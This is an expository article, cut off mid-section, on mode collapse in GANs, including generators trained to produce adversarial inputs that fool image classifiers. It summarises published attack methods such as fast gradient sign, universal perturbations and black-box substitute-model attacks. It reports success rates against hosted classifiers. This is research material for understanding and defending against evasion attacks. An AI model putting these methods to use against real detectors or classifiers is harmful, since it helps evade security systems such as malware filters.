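# Mode collapse in generative adversarial networks that produce adversarial inputs, and diversity regularisers as a remedy

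## What are adversarial inputs, and how can a generator produce them?

An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is an input made so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the standard example, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a copy with slightly altered pixels, though the two look the same to a person. The model under attack is called the target classifier. The weakness remains common, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies such attacks as "evasion" and traces them back to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. Images are the most studied case, but NIST also lists malware detectors, intrusion detectors, speech recognisers and text models among the systems that researchers have since evaded.

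### Small changes, universal changes, and no original at all

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they wrote the search for an adversarial input as an optimisation problem. Take an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier $f$, and a wrong label $l$. Then find the smallest change $r$ for which the classifier answers $l$:

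$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The change $r$ is the perturbation. An exact solution is hard to compute, so "Intriguing properties of neural networks" approximates it with a general-purpose numerical optimiser, one image at a time. For every image and network tested, the paper reports a barely visible perturbation that misleads the network. In one figure, the classifier AlexNet labels a whole column of altered pictures "ostrich". Some of the altered images also misled networks trained separately on different data, a property that later researchers call transferability.

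Most later work fixes a limit on the size of the perturbation in advance. The most common rule, $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, lets every pixel move by at most $\epsilon$. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that one step within this limit is often enough to make a classifier err. Its fast gradient sign method sets the perturbation to $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$, where $J$ is the classifier's loss, so each pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The paper attributes the effect of such small changes to the model being roughly linear, which means that it approximately computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If $n$ inputs each move by $\epsilon$ in the direction of their weight, and the weights have average size $w$, the sum moves by $\epsilon w n$, which grows with the number of pixels even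 though $\epsilon$ is fixed. The paper also reports that adversarial training, which means training on such inputs with their correct labels, cut a network's error rate on them from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Each of these perturbations belongs to one input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single vector $v$ that works on nearly all of them:

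$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat k(x+v)\neq \hat k(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of natural images, $\hat k(x)$ is the classifier's label, $\xi$ is the size limit, and $1-\delta$ is the desired fooling rate, the share of inputs whose label changes. A vector that meets both conditions is a universal perturbation. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) treats it as an ordinary perturbation with the extra constraint that it may not depend on the input. Perturbations that meet this constraint can still be surprisingly effective. With $\xi=10$, on a scale where the largest pixel value in an image averages about 250, one vector changed the label of 93.7% of 50,000 test images on the network VGG-F.

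Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that a network has many universal perturbations. They made five by shuffling the same images into different orders, and the normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. The wrong answers varied much less, since the network assigned most perturbed images to a few "dominant labels". As a defence, they trained VGG-F further on images carrying perturbations from a pool of ten. This gave little protection against new perturbations, as a newly computed one still fooled the network on 76.2% of images.

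*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines adversarial inputs without reference to an original image. An unrestricted adversarial input is any realistic image that people and the classifier label differently. The definition covers perturbed images, and also a stop sign manufactured from scratch in a different font or size, which drivers recognise but a car's classifier misclassifies.

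### What the attacker knows

The fast gradient sign method needs the gradient of the target classifier, so the attacker must have the model's weights. NIST calls this the white-box setting, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the training data, architecture and hyperparameters. Researchers make this strong assumption mainly to test a system against the worst case. In the black-box setting, the attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. In gray-box settings, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

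Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used a substitute model to apply white-box methods in the black-box setting. They sent inputs to the target, recorded its labels, trained their own network on the pairs, and then used that network's gradients to compute adversarial inputs. The attack relies on transferability, meaning that inputs that fool the substitute also fool the target. A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the resulting inputs, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. Recent papers often use different terms. For example, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, call the substitute the "surrogate" and the target the "victim".

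### The game between generator and discriminator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced it as a way to produce new data resembling a training set. (The "adversarial" in the name refers to the contest between the networks and has nothing to do with adversarial inputs.) The generator $G$ turns a latent vector $z$, a list of random numbers, into an output $G(z)$ such as an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and returns the probability that it came from the real data. The two play this game:

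$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G),\qquad V(D,G)=R(D)+F(D,G)$$

Here $R(D)$ is the average of $\log D(x)$ over real images $x$, and $F(D,G)$ is the average of $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ over latent vectors $z$. The first term is large when the discriminator gives real images a probability near 1, and the second is large when it gives generated images a probability near 0. Training the discriminator raises the sum. The generator affects only the second term, and training the generator lowers it. "Generative Adversarial Nets" compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

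In practice the two networks take turns. The training program draws a batch of latent vectors and a batch of real images and adjusts the discriminator's weights one or more times, then draws fresh latent vectors and adjusts the generator's weights once. Early in training the discriminator rejects generated images with near certainty, and there the curve of $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ is so flat that the generator gets almost no gradient, so most implementations train the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

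Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the game has a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. The proof does not cover real training. Goodfellow (2016) notes in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that it assumes each network can change its outputs directly, whereas real training changes weights.

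### From one adversarial input to a supply of them

The method of Szegedy and colleagues starts again for each image. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, instead trained a neural network to produce adversarial inputs. Training takes time and needs the target classifier, but afterwards one pass through the network turns any image into an adversarial one, with no further access to the target. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, timed their own generator, AdvGAN. It made 1,000 adversarial inputs in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than three hours for optimisation. These times exclude training the generator.

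Song and colleagues combined the two approaches. They trained a GAN on ordinary images, with a generator that takes a class label as well as $z$, and then searched its latent space for a $z$ whose image the target would misclassify. On handwritten digits, they attacked a defence with a mathematical guarantee that perturbations below a set size could fool it on at most 5.8% of its training images. Crowd workers recognised 88.8% of the images that fooled it as the intended digit. These results don't violate the guarantee, which covers only small perturbations. The search loss also contains a term that keeps $z$ near a randomly drawn starting point. Song and colleagues warn that without this term the search might end at the same image every time for a given class, so repetition is a risk even when an attacker optimises inputs one by one.

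Training a generator is now one of several ways to produce adversarial inputs. Wang and colleagues sort attacks that rely on transferability into six classes, one of which trains a generator. Diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise, have also replaced GANs in some attacks. *TAIGen* (2025) attributes this change to the poor quality of GAN images on high-quality datasets, and *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) surveys diffusion-based attacks on text, vision and combined models.

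### Three ways to arrange the training

Attack generators differ mainly in which networks judge their output during training. AdvGAN has two judges, a realism discriminator and a frozen target classifier, meaning one whose weights stay fixed while the generator trains. The generator takes an image $x$ and returns a perturbation $G(x)$, and the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

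The fooling loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the target gives the attacker's chosen label. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$ is the GAN objective with $x+G(x)$ in place of $G(z)$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$ penalises perturbations above a set size. The discriminator makes the images look more realistic and also raises the attack's success rate, which Xiao and colleagues report as 98.3% with it and 91.1% without it on handwritten digits. In a test on larger photographs, people shown an original beside its adversarial copy picked the copy as more realistic 49.4% of the time, which is about chance. Models that had undergone adversarial training were much harder to fool, and AdvGAN's success rate against them was between 5.6% and 29.5%.

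Baluja and Fischer's perturbation network has no discriminator, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, names as the difference between it and AdvGAN. The frozen classifier takes the discriminator's place. The loss has two parts, the distance between the new image and the original, and the distance between the classifier's output and the output the attacker wants. When Baluja and Fischer cut the weight on the first part from 0.010 to 0.001, one of their network designs went from reaching its target label 69.1% of the time to 95.9%, but the digits looked less like the originals. A generator can also be trained this way without taking an image as input, as in NAG, which turns a latent vector into a universal perturbation.

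A generator can also train in turns with a detector or, as in Xiao and colleagues' black-box attack, with a substitute for the target. They first trained the substitute on the target's outputs for ordinary images, froze it, and trained the generator against it. The generator had low success rates against most of the real targets, down to 10.3% on a network for small colour photographs. In a second version, they ran the newest generated images through the target after each generator update and retrained the substitute on the results before updating the generator again. Success on that network rose to 78.5%. With this method, the generator trains against a changing model, much as in the original GAN. Hu and Tan had already applied GANs to malware in 2017. A defender can use the same procedure by retraining the detector itself on the generator's output.

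### Mode collapse

In mode collapse, a generator produces far fewer kinds of output than it should, whatever latent vector it receives. A mode is a peak in the distribution of the data, or loosely one kind of output. According to Goodfellow's tutorial, complete collapse, in which every latent vector leads to the same output, is rare. Partial collapse is common, and can produce many images with the same colours or textures, or many views of one dog. The tutorial does not attribute mode collapse to any particular loss function.

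Collapse also takes two forms that are easy to confuse. Suppose a generator is trained on handwritten digits. If it produces only 1s and 7s, even in many handwriting styles, the other eight digits are missing, which is called mode dropping. If it produces all ten digits but every 3 is identical, this is many-to-one collapse, because thousands of latent vectors map to one image. Counting which digits appear would reveal the missing eight but not the identical 3s. The 2014 GAN paper calls many-to-one collapse "the Helvetica scenario".

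An attack generator without a latent vector receives only the image $x$, so it gives each image exactly one perturbation, and any variety in its output comes from the images. Baluja and Fischer claim "exceptional diversity of output" for generators of this kind, and Xiao and colleagues also describe the adversarial inputs from theirs as diverse. If such a generator collapsed completely, it would return the same perturbation for every image, which would be a universal perturbation.

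Variety matters to an attacker because a defender who has collected a few outputs of a collapsed generator can train a filter that blocks the rest. It also matters to a defender because a model adversarially trained on similar inputs remains vulnerable to others, as VGG-F did after training on ten perturbations.

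## Why does a generator trained to fool a discriminator produce so few distinct outputs?

Researchers first observed mode collapse in ordinary GANs, before attack generators existed. The generator in an ordinary GAN trains only to resemble a data set, and most theory about the causes of mode collapse concerns that setting. Mode collapse is also easier to study there, because the training data show how much variety the generator should have. Nearly all of the explanations date from 2014 to 2018, and each came with its own change to the discriminator or the training procedure. Not all of the explanations are compatible. Yang (2022), in *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions*, still described the mechanism behind such training failures as "largely obscure".

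### The best reply to a fixed discriminator

Suppose training pauses and the discriminator stays as it is. Which generator would then have the lowest loss? Each latent vector contributes separately to the term that the generator controls, the average of $\log(1-D(G(z)))$, so that average is lowest when every latent vector leads to the image with the highest score. Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, wrote out the proof for any continuous discriminator on a closed and bounded data space, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1:

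$$G^*(z) \in \arg\max_x D(x) \quad \text{for every } z$$

If two images tie for the highest score, the generator may produce both, but doing so doesn't lower its loss. Complete collapse to one of them therefore exactly minimises the loss used in each generator update.

In theory, the minimax order of the GAN game, $\min_G \max_D V(D,G)$, prevents mode collapse. Each candidate generator is evaluated against its best discriminator, which would give a constantly repeated image a score near zero. In the maximin order, $\max_D \min_G V(D,G)$, the generator is optimised against a fixed discriminator, and a single image is enough to minimise $V$. Barnett adds that a discriminator outputting ½ everywhere gives the game a value of $-\log 4$, the same as at the perfect solution, whatever the generator produces. A generator that always outputs one image is therefore a valid solution of the maximin game.

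In practice, training alternates small gradient steps on the two networks, and Goodfellow argues that this does not clearly favour minimax over maximin or the reverse. Practitioners hope for minimax behaviour but often get maximin. He illustrates this with a 2016 experiment by Metz and colleagues, in which the target was a set of Gaussian clusters (bell-shaped clouds of points) in a plane. The generator settled on one cluster at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject the current one.

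Such cycling needs no neural network. In a game that Goodfellow sets as an exercise, one player controls a number $x$ and tries to lower $V=xy$, while the other controls $y$ and tries to raise it. With very small gradient steps, the two numbers follow

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad x(t)=x(0)\cos t-y(0)\sin t$$

This is a circle around the equilibrium at (0, 0). Both players always move in the direction that improves their own result, but they never get closer to the equilibrium.

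Metz and colleagues proposed unrolled GANs as a remedy. Before each generator update, the program simulates $k$ further discriminator updates and computes the generator's loss against the result. It takes the gradient through all $k$ steps, so the gradient reflects how the discriminator would respond. If the generator moved all its outputs to one image, the simulated discriminator would score that image lower, and the loss would already include the lower score. Training a discriminator to its optimum takes tens of thousands of steps, but Goodfellow reports that ten or fewer simulated steps noticeably reduced mode dropping. The method adds computation to every generator update, and as of 2016 nobody had applied it to ImageNet, a large photograph collection used as a standard test.

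Li, Madry and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics*, tested this explanation in a model small enough to analyse exactly. The target was an equal mixture of two bell curves on a line, centred at −0.5 and 0.5. The generator had two adjustable numbers, the centres of its own two curves. The discriminator had two intervals and output 1 inside them and 0 outside. In this model a program can compute the best discriminator directly. Li and colleagues proved that a generator facing the best discriminator at every step reaches the target from practically any starting position, as long as its two centres start at different points.

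They then ran ordinary gradient training from a grid of starting points, with 120 random discriminators for each point and 3,000 steps per run. This often failed. Training with five unrolled steps succeeded more often but still failed frequently. Training with the exact best discriminator always succeeded unless the generator's two centres started at the same value. In that case all three methods failed, because identical curves receive identical gradients and never separate.

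Li and colleagues also identified a way gradient steps fail, which they named discriminator collapse. If one of the discriminator's intervals lies where generated points outnumber real ones, gradient steps shrink it to zero width. It then never widens again and contributes nothing to the generator's gradient. Extra discriminator steps do not help, because they only shrink the interval sooner. The model is tiny, but the comparison is unusually clean because the loss and the generator stayed the same and only the quality of the discriminator's response changed.

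### Scoring one sample at a time

Goodfellow compares the generator to a reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards. Each latent vector $z$ produces one output, whose reward depends on $D(G(z))$ and not on the other outputs. A thousand copies of one convincing photograph can therefore all score well. After the discriminator trains on a batch full of copies, it gives that photograph a lower score. But the copies all receive the same gradient, so they tend to change in the same way.

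*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) proposes a direct remedy called packing. The discriminator receives $m$ samples, either all real or all generated, and classifies them together as one pack. Only its input layer has to grow, and the generator does not change.

A small calculation shows why packing counts against missing modes in particular. Let the real data be spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. Generator A produces only values between 0.2 and 1, so it misses a fifth of the data. Generator B covers the whole interval unevenly, with density 0.6 on the lower half and 1.4 on the upper half. Total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, is 0.2 for both generators, so the best possible discriminator of single samples has the same advantage against each. In packs, the two generators come apart:

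| Samples per pack | Distance for A (misses a fifth) | Distance for B (uneven) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

For A the distance is $1-0.8^m$, the probability that a real pack includes at least one value from the gap. Packing thus penalises a missing region much more than a thinly covered one. In a test where each image combined three handwritten digits in its colour channels, giving 1,000 classes, PacGAN with packs of two produced all 1,000, while an ordinary convolutional GAN produced about 100.

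Minibatch discrimination also lets the discriminator compare samples, by adding features that measure how close they are to one another. Batch normalisation has a similar effect by accident. It rescales each internal feature of the generator by that feature's mean and spread within the batch, so a batch must contain some variation. Unterthiner, Nessler and colleagues (2017) note in *Coulomb GANs* that this makes collapse less likely. However, the batch statistics can influence the images more than the latent vectors do. Goodfellow shows one batch of sixteen images that were all orange and another that were all green for this reason.

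### Collapse as a stable resting point

The cycling generator never settles. Unterthiner and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which training converges and the generator is still collapsed. Their example relies on a formula from the original GAN paper. For a fixed generator with density $p_g$ and real data with density $p_r$, the best discriminator maximises $p_r\log D+p_g\log(1-D)$ separately at each point $x$, which gives

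$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_r(x)}{p_r(x)+p_g(x)}$$

Now let the real data form two distant clusters, each with half of the data and with nothing in between. The generator has collapsed onto the first cluster and reproduces its shape perfectly. Everywhere in that cluster the generated density is twice the real density, so the discriminator outputs

$$D^*=\frac{0.5}{0.5+1}=\frac13$$

The discriminator outputs a constant ⅓ in the first cluster and 1 in the second, which contains only real data. The generator learns from the discriminator's slope at generated points, and that slope is zero in the first cluster. A generated point there has a loss of $-\log\frac13\approx1.10$. Its loss would be 0 in the second cluster, but no gradient moves it there.

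The state is also stable. When random fluctuation puts a generated point just outside the first cluster, where there are no real data, the discriminator learns to score it low and the gradient pushes it back. If the generated points bunch up inside the cluster, the discriminator's output there drops slightly below ⅓ and the gradient spreads them out again. Neither network can improve by a small change, so this is a local Nash equilibrium.

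Moving 1% of the generated points to the second cluster would change the distribution only slightly, but the generator's output for some latent vectors would have to jump the whole distance between the clusters. Training moves outputs by small amounts, so it cannot make that jump.

The remedy of Unterthiner and colleagues, the Coulomb GAN, borrows from electrostatics. Generated points attract real ones and repel each other, and the discriminator learns the resulting potential in place of a probability:

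$$\Phi(a)=\int \big(p_r(b)-p_g(b)\big)\,k(a,b)\,db$$

The kernel $k$ shrinks with the distance between $a$ and $b$ but never reaches zero, so distant points still affect the potential. In the two-cluster example, the first cluster has a net charge of $0.5-1=-0.5$ and the second has $+0.5$. The potential rises from the first towards the second, which pulls generated points across the gap. Unterthiner and colleagues proved that this game has only one Nash equilibrium, at which the generator matches the data. The proof assumes that generated points can move freely and that the discriminator learns the potential exactly. They acknowledge that real networks, trained through their weights, can still get stuck.

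### Is the loss function to blame?

Another explanation starts from $-\log D(G(z))$, the substitute loss that most implementations give the generator. Cohen and Giryes (2022), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, derive what this substitute does when the discriminator is optimal. The derivation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $KL(p\|q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, which measures how far $q$ is from $p$ and depends on the order of the two. From the formula for $D^*$,

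$$KL(p_g\|p_r)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\log\frac{1-D^*(x)}{D^*(x)}$$

Splitting the logarithm and rearranging gives

$$-\mathbb{E}_{p_g}\log D^* = KL(p_g\|p_r)-2\,JS(p_r\|p_g)+2\log 2+\mathbb{E}_{p_r}\log D^*$$

Here $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that never exceeds $\log 2$. Cohen and Giryes treat the last two terms as constant, which is correct as long as the discriminator stays fixed during the generator's update. Since the $JS$ term is bounded, they conclude that the first term dominates. That term is called the reverse KL divergence because maximum-likelihood training minimises KL in the opposite direction, $KL(p_r\|p_g)$.

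The direction of the KL divergence matters a great deal when modes are missing. If a generator omits a share $s$ of the data and reproduces the rest perfectly, its reverse KL divergence is $-\log(1-s)$, which is 0.11 when it omits a tenth of the data and 0.69 when it omits half. The forward divergence is infinite in both cases, because some real data have probability zero under the generator. The reverse divergence becomes infinite when the generator produces something that never occurs in the data. A generator that minimises the reverse divergence therefore does better by omitting a mode than by producing poor examples of it. Cohen and Giryes infer that mode collapse is inherent in this loss and that no change of architecture can cure it.

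Goodfellow rejected this view in 2016, although he once believed that the divergence explained why GAN images are sharp. He notes that GANs whose loss approximates the forward divergence still select a small number of modes. He also argues that minimising the reverse divergence leads a model to cover as many modes as its capacity allows, whereas GANs often cover far fewer. The formula above supports this second point, because $-\log(1-s)$ is small for small omissions but always positive, so a generator able to add a missing mode would lower its loss by doing so. He attributes collapse to a defect in the training procedure.

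The Wasserstein GAN, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2017, changes the loss for a different reason. The Wasserstein distance is the least total work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting the probability moved times the distance. Barnett explains its advantage with two parallel lines. Let the data lie on one line and the generator's outputs on another, a distance $\theta$ away. The Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, so it shrinks as the lines approach. The Jensen–Shannon divergence equals $\log 2$ at every distance except zero, so it gives no indication of which way to move. Training uses an equivalent formula:

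$$W(p_r,p_g)=\sup_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}f(x)$$

The supremum runs over functions $f$ whose slope never exceeds 1. A network called the critic serves as $f$ and replaces the discriminator. With two clusters on a line, half of the generated points have to move from the first cluster to the second, so the best critic rises at slope 1 from the first to the second. A generated point in the first cluster therefore has a gradient that points towards the second. This gradient was missing in the example of Unterthiner and colleagues.

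WGAN-GP, a widely used version, enforces the slope limit by adding the penalty $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_u(\|\nabla D(u)\|-1)^2$ to the critic's loss, where $u$ is a random point on the line between a real and a generated sample. With this loss, the critic can safely be trained nearly to its optimum before each generator step. Doing so in an ordinary GAN risks a vanishing gradient. But Nagarajan and Kolter proved that the generator and critic in a Wasserstein GAN can circle around the equilibrium without reaching it, so a better distance does not remove the cycling.

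### What a discriminator of limited size can detect

All of these arguments allow the discriminator to be as good as the mathematics requires. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, asked what a discriminator with a fixed number of parameters, $p$, can enforce. Take a target distribution $\mu$, draw $m$ samples from it, and let $\hat\mu$ be the distribution that returns one of those $m$ samples at random. Their result is that if

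$$m\;\ge\;\frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2\log(L L_\phi\, p/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

then, with probability at least $1-e^{-p}$, no discriminator of that size can separate $\hat\mu$ from $\mu$ by more than $\epsilon$. In the formula, $c$ is a constant, $\Delta$ limits the size of the function applied to the discriminator's output, and $L$ and $L_\phi$ limit how fast the discriminator and that function can change. Leaving the logarithm and the constants aside, a generator needs only about $p/\epsilon^2$ distinct outputs to pass.

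A network with $p$ parameters can represent only a limited number of substantially different discriminators. A large enough set of samples therefore gets nearly the same average score as the whole distribution from every one of these discriminators. More real training data would not help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size.

The theorem proves that the GAN objective cannot guarantee full diversity, but it does not predict that training will end with ten images. For a discriminator with a million parameters and $\epsilon=0.1$, $p/\epsilon^2$ is 100 million images. That may be far fewer than the real distribution contains, but it is far more than the few repeated images of a badly collapsed generator. A larger discriminator would not necessarily prevent such a collapse. Arora and Zhang later looked for limited variety in trained GANs with the "birthday test", which estimates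 the number of distinct outputs from how often duplicates appear.

Arora and colleagues also suggested that the game between a single generator and a single discriminator may have no equilibrium, just as rock-paper-scissors has none for players who must always make the same move. They proved that a mixture of generators does have an approximate equilibrium, and tried mixtures of five generators and five discriminators on small colour photographs. The mixture scored 7.72 on the Inception score, an automatic rating of quality and variety, compared with 7.16 for the single GAN and 7.34 for a single GAN with five times the parameters. Some members of the mixture tended to drop out during training as their weights shrank, so the researchers added a loss term that kept the weights close to equal.

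### Catastrophic forgetting

At each step the discriminator trains on real data and the generator's current outputs, not on outputs from earlier steps. *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in GANs* (Thanh-Tung and Tran, 2018) treats this as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned on an old task while training on a new one.

In one experiment, a small GAN was trained on eight Gaussian clusters arranged in a circle. The discriminator gave higher scores to points further from the current generated points, whether or not there were real data there. All the generated points therefore received gradients in roughly the same direction, so they moved as a group and never spread out. They travelled around the circle, visiting regions that the discriminator had once learned to reject but no longer did. After 20,000 steps, both networks were very similar to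 what they had been after 3,000.

Handwritten digits are too high-dimensional to plot, so Thanh-Tung and Tran took a real image $x$ and a random direction $u$ and recorded the score $D(x+ku)$ as $k$ ran from −100 to 100. The image becomes noisier as $k$ moves away from zero, so a good discriminator's score would peak at $k=0$. Instead, the score fell steadily along $u$ at training step 100,000, and at step 200,000 it rose along the same direction around the same images. This happened in all ten runs.

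Thanh-Tung and Tran studied the effect of memory in a still simpler experiment, where the data consist of a single point at 0 and the generator outputs a single number. They proved that the best small discriminator against the current output always slopes in one direction, so it gives high scores to outputs on the far side of 0, including old ones. When they kept one old output in the training batch, the discriminator developed a peak at 0 and the generator came close to it. Storing old outputs is impractical for images because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Optimisers with momentum, which add a running total of past gradients to each step, preserve some of the same information with little extra storage.

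Zero-centred gradient penalties make old knowledge stay useful. The best known, R1, comes from Mescheder and colleagues (2018) and adds

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}\|\nabla D(x)\|^2$$

to the discriminator's loss. It pushes the slope towards zero at every real data point. Because training also raises the discriminator's score at those points, each of them tends to become a local peak. Generated points then climb towards whichever peak is nearest, in different directions, and so they spread out. A peak at each real image is also the right answer whatever the generator is currently producing, so later training has no reason to erase it.

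The penalty also damps the cycling. In the game $V=xy$, let $y$ stand for the slope of the discriminator and add a penalty, so that $dy/dt=x-\gamma y$ while $dx/dt$ remains $-y$. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{x^2+y^2}{2}=-xy+xy-\gamma y^2=-\gamma y^2$$

The distance from the equilibrium, which was constant before, now shrinks whenever $y$ is not zero, and the circle becomes an inward spiral.

R1 acts only at real data points, and Thanh-Tung and Tran found that very noisy images far from the data could still score higher than real ones. Their variant, 0GP, applies the zero-slope penalty along the lines between real and generated samples, which makes the peaks wider. With a penalty strength of $\lambda=100$ the digits were varied, but with $\lambda=10$ the peaks were narrow, the areas between them were flat, and mild collapse returned.

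### Which explanations conflict

Cohen and Giryes attribute mode collapse to the loss, while Goodfellow attributes it to the training procedure. An experiment by Li and colleagues supports Goodfellow's explanation. With the same loss, the same generator collapsed when trained against gradient-trained discriminators but recovered the target when trained against an exact one. This shows that poor training is enough to cause collapse, but the experiment did not use the usual $-\log D$ loss, so it remains unclear whether that loss makes collapse worse.

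Li and colleagues' generator always succeeds against the best discriminator, whereas Unterthiner and colleagues' generator gets stuck against the best discriminator. The difference comes from the data. Li and colleagues use bell curves, which overlap everywhere, so the best discriminator always gives the generator some slope to follow. The overlap fades quickly with distance, and their convergence guarantee weakens accordingly, with gradients that can shrink like $e^{-C^2}$ when the centres are about $C$ apart. In Unterthiner and colleagues' two-cluster example, the overlap is exactly zero. A better discriminator therefore cures collapse among neighbouring modes but may do nothing for distant ones. Photographs of different kinds of object are probably closer to the second case, which favours losses that act at a distance.

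Forgetting and a stable resting point should look different during training. If the discriminator forgets, the output for a given latent vector should keep changing, and in the digit experiments without a penalty it did, turning from one digit into another. At a resting point, the output should stop changing while variety remains low. Thanh-Tung and Tran observed something close to this with the weaker 0GP penalty, under which real images remained peaks and collapse still appeared. So forgetting is one cause of collapse, but collapse can occur without it. The theorem of Arora and colleagues is compatible with both explanations. It limits the diversity that a GAN of a given size can guarantee, and diversity in these small experiments fell far below that limit.

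### GAN training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers no longer train GANs at the scale of the experiments above or with the same plain losses. The closest thing to a current standard is R3GAN, which Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues describe in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025). It combines several of the older remedies and drops most of the tricks that earlier GANs relied on, including the batch statistics that StyleGAN2 fed to its discriminator.

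R3GAN scores samples in pairs. The discriminator returns an unrestricted score, and its loss for a real image $x$ and a generated image $G(z)$ is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-(D(x)-D(G(z)))}\big)$$

The paired loss trains the discriminator to score a particular real image above a generated one, and the generator's loss is the same with the two scores exchanged. With the classic loss, a generator can succeed by moving all its outputs across a single boundary between "generated" and "real". Sun, Fang and Schwing showed in 2020 that the classic loss has many bad basins, regions of the loss surface that correspond to collapsed generators, and that the paired loss has none. The absence of bad basins does not guarantee that gradient steps will lead a generator out of collapse. Huang and colleagues showed that training with the paired loss alone can fail to converge, and added two zero-centred penalties,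 R1 on real images and R2 on generated ones.

The R3GAN comparison on the 1,000-class digit test is also evidence on whether the loss contributes to collapse. With R1 alone, training failed under either loss. With both penalties, training was stable, and the paired loss produced all 1,000 classes while the classic loss produced 693. Goodfellow was right that the training procedure can cause collapse, but too quick to rule out the loss entirely, though the pairing mattered here, not the reverse KL divergence. On photographs of faces at 256 × 256 pixels, R3GAN had a Fréchet inception distance (a measure of the difference between generated and real images, where lower is better) of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

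Diffusion models have taken over most image generation, and adversarial training now often serves to speed them up. In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) took a trained diffusion model, which needs many steps per video, and trained it further against a discriminator until it needed only one. To approximate the R1 gradient penalty with less computation, they penalised any difference between the discriminator's scores for a real video and a slightly noisy copy of it. A generator that starts from a diffusion model already covers much of the data's variety, so adversarial training only has to preserve it.

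Every remedy from unrolling to R3GAN changes how the discriminator trains or what it compares. An attack generator trained only against a frozen target classifier has no such discriminator to change.

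## What changes when the network to be fooled is a fixed classifier?

Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, built an attack generator by taking an ordinary GAN and putting a trained image classifier in the discriminator's place. Their generator turns a latent vector into a universal perturbation. In each training step, the program adds a batch of perturbations to a batch of photographs, runs the results through the classifier, and adjusts the generator to lower the fooling loss

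$$L_f=-\log(1-q'_c)$$

Here $q'_c$ is the classifier's probability, after the perturbation, for the label it originally predicted. The classifier's weights never change.

### A target that does not react

In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator learns to give a repeated output a low score, and *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) describes the generator responding by moving to another mode. The generator may only cycle between modes, but it cannot stay at one. A fixed classifier does not learn, so it responds to a perturbation the same way however often the generator repeats it.

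The gradient for unrolled GANs shows what is missing. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, split it into two terms, where $\theta_G$ are the generator's weights and $\theta_D^K$ are the discriminator's weights after $K$ simulated updates:

$$\frac{df_K}{d\theta_G}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_G}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_D^K}\,\frac{d\theta_D^K}{d\theta_G}$$

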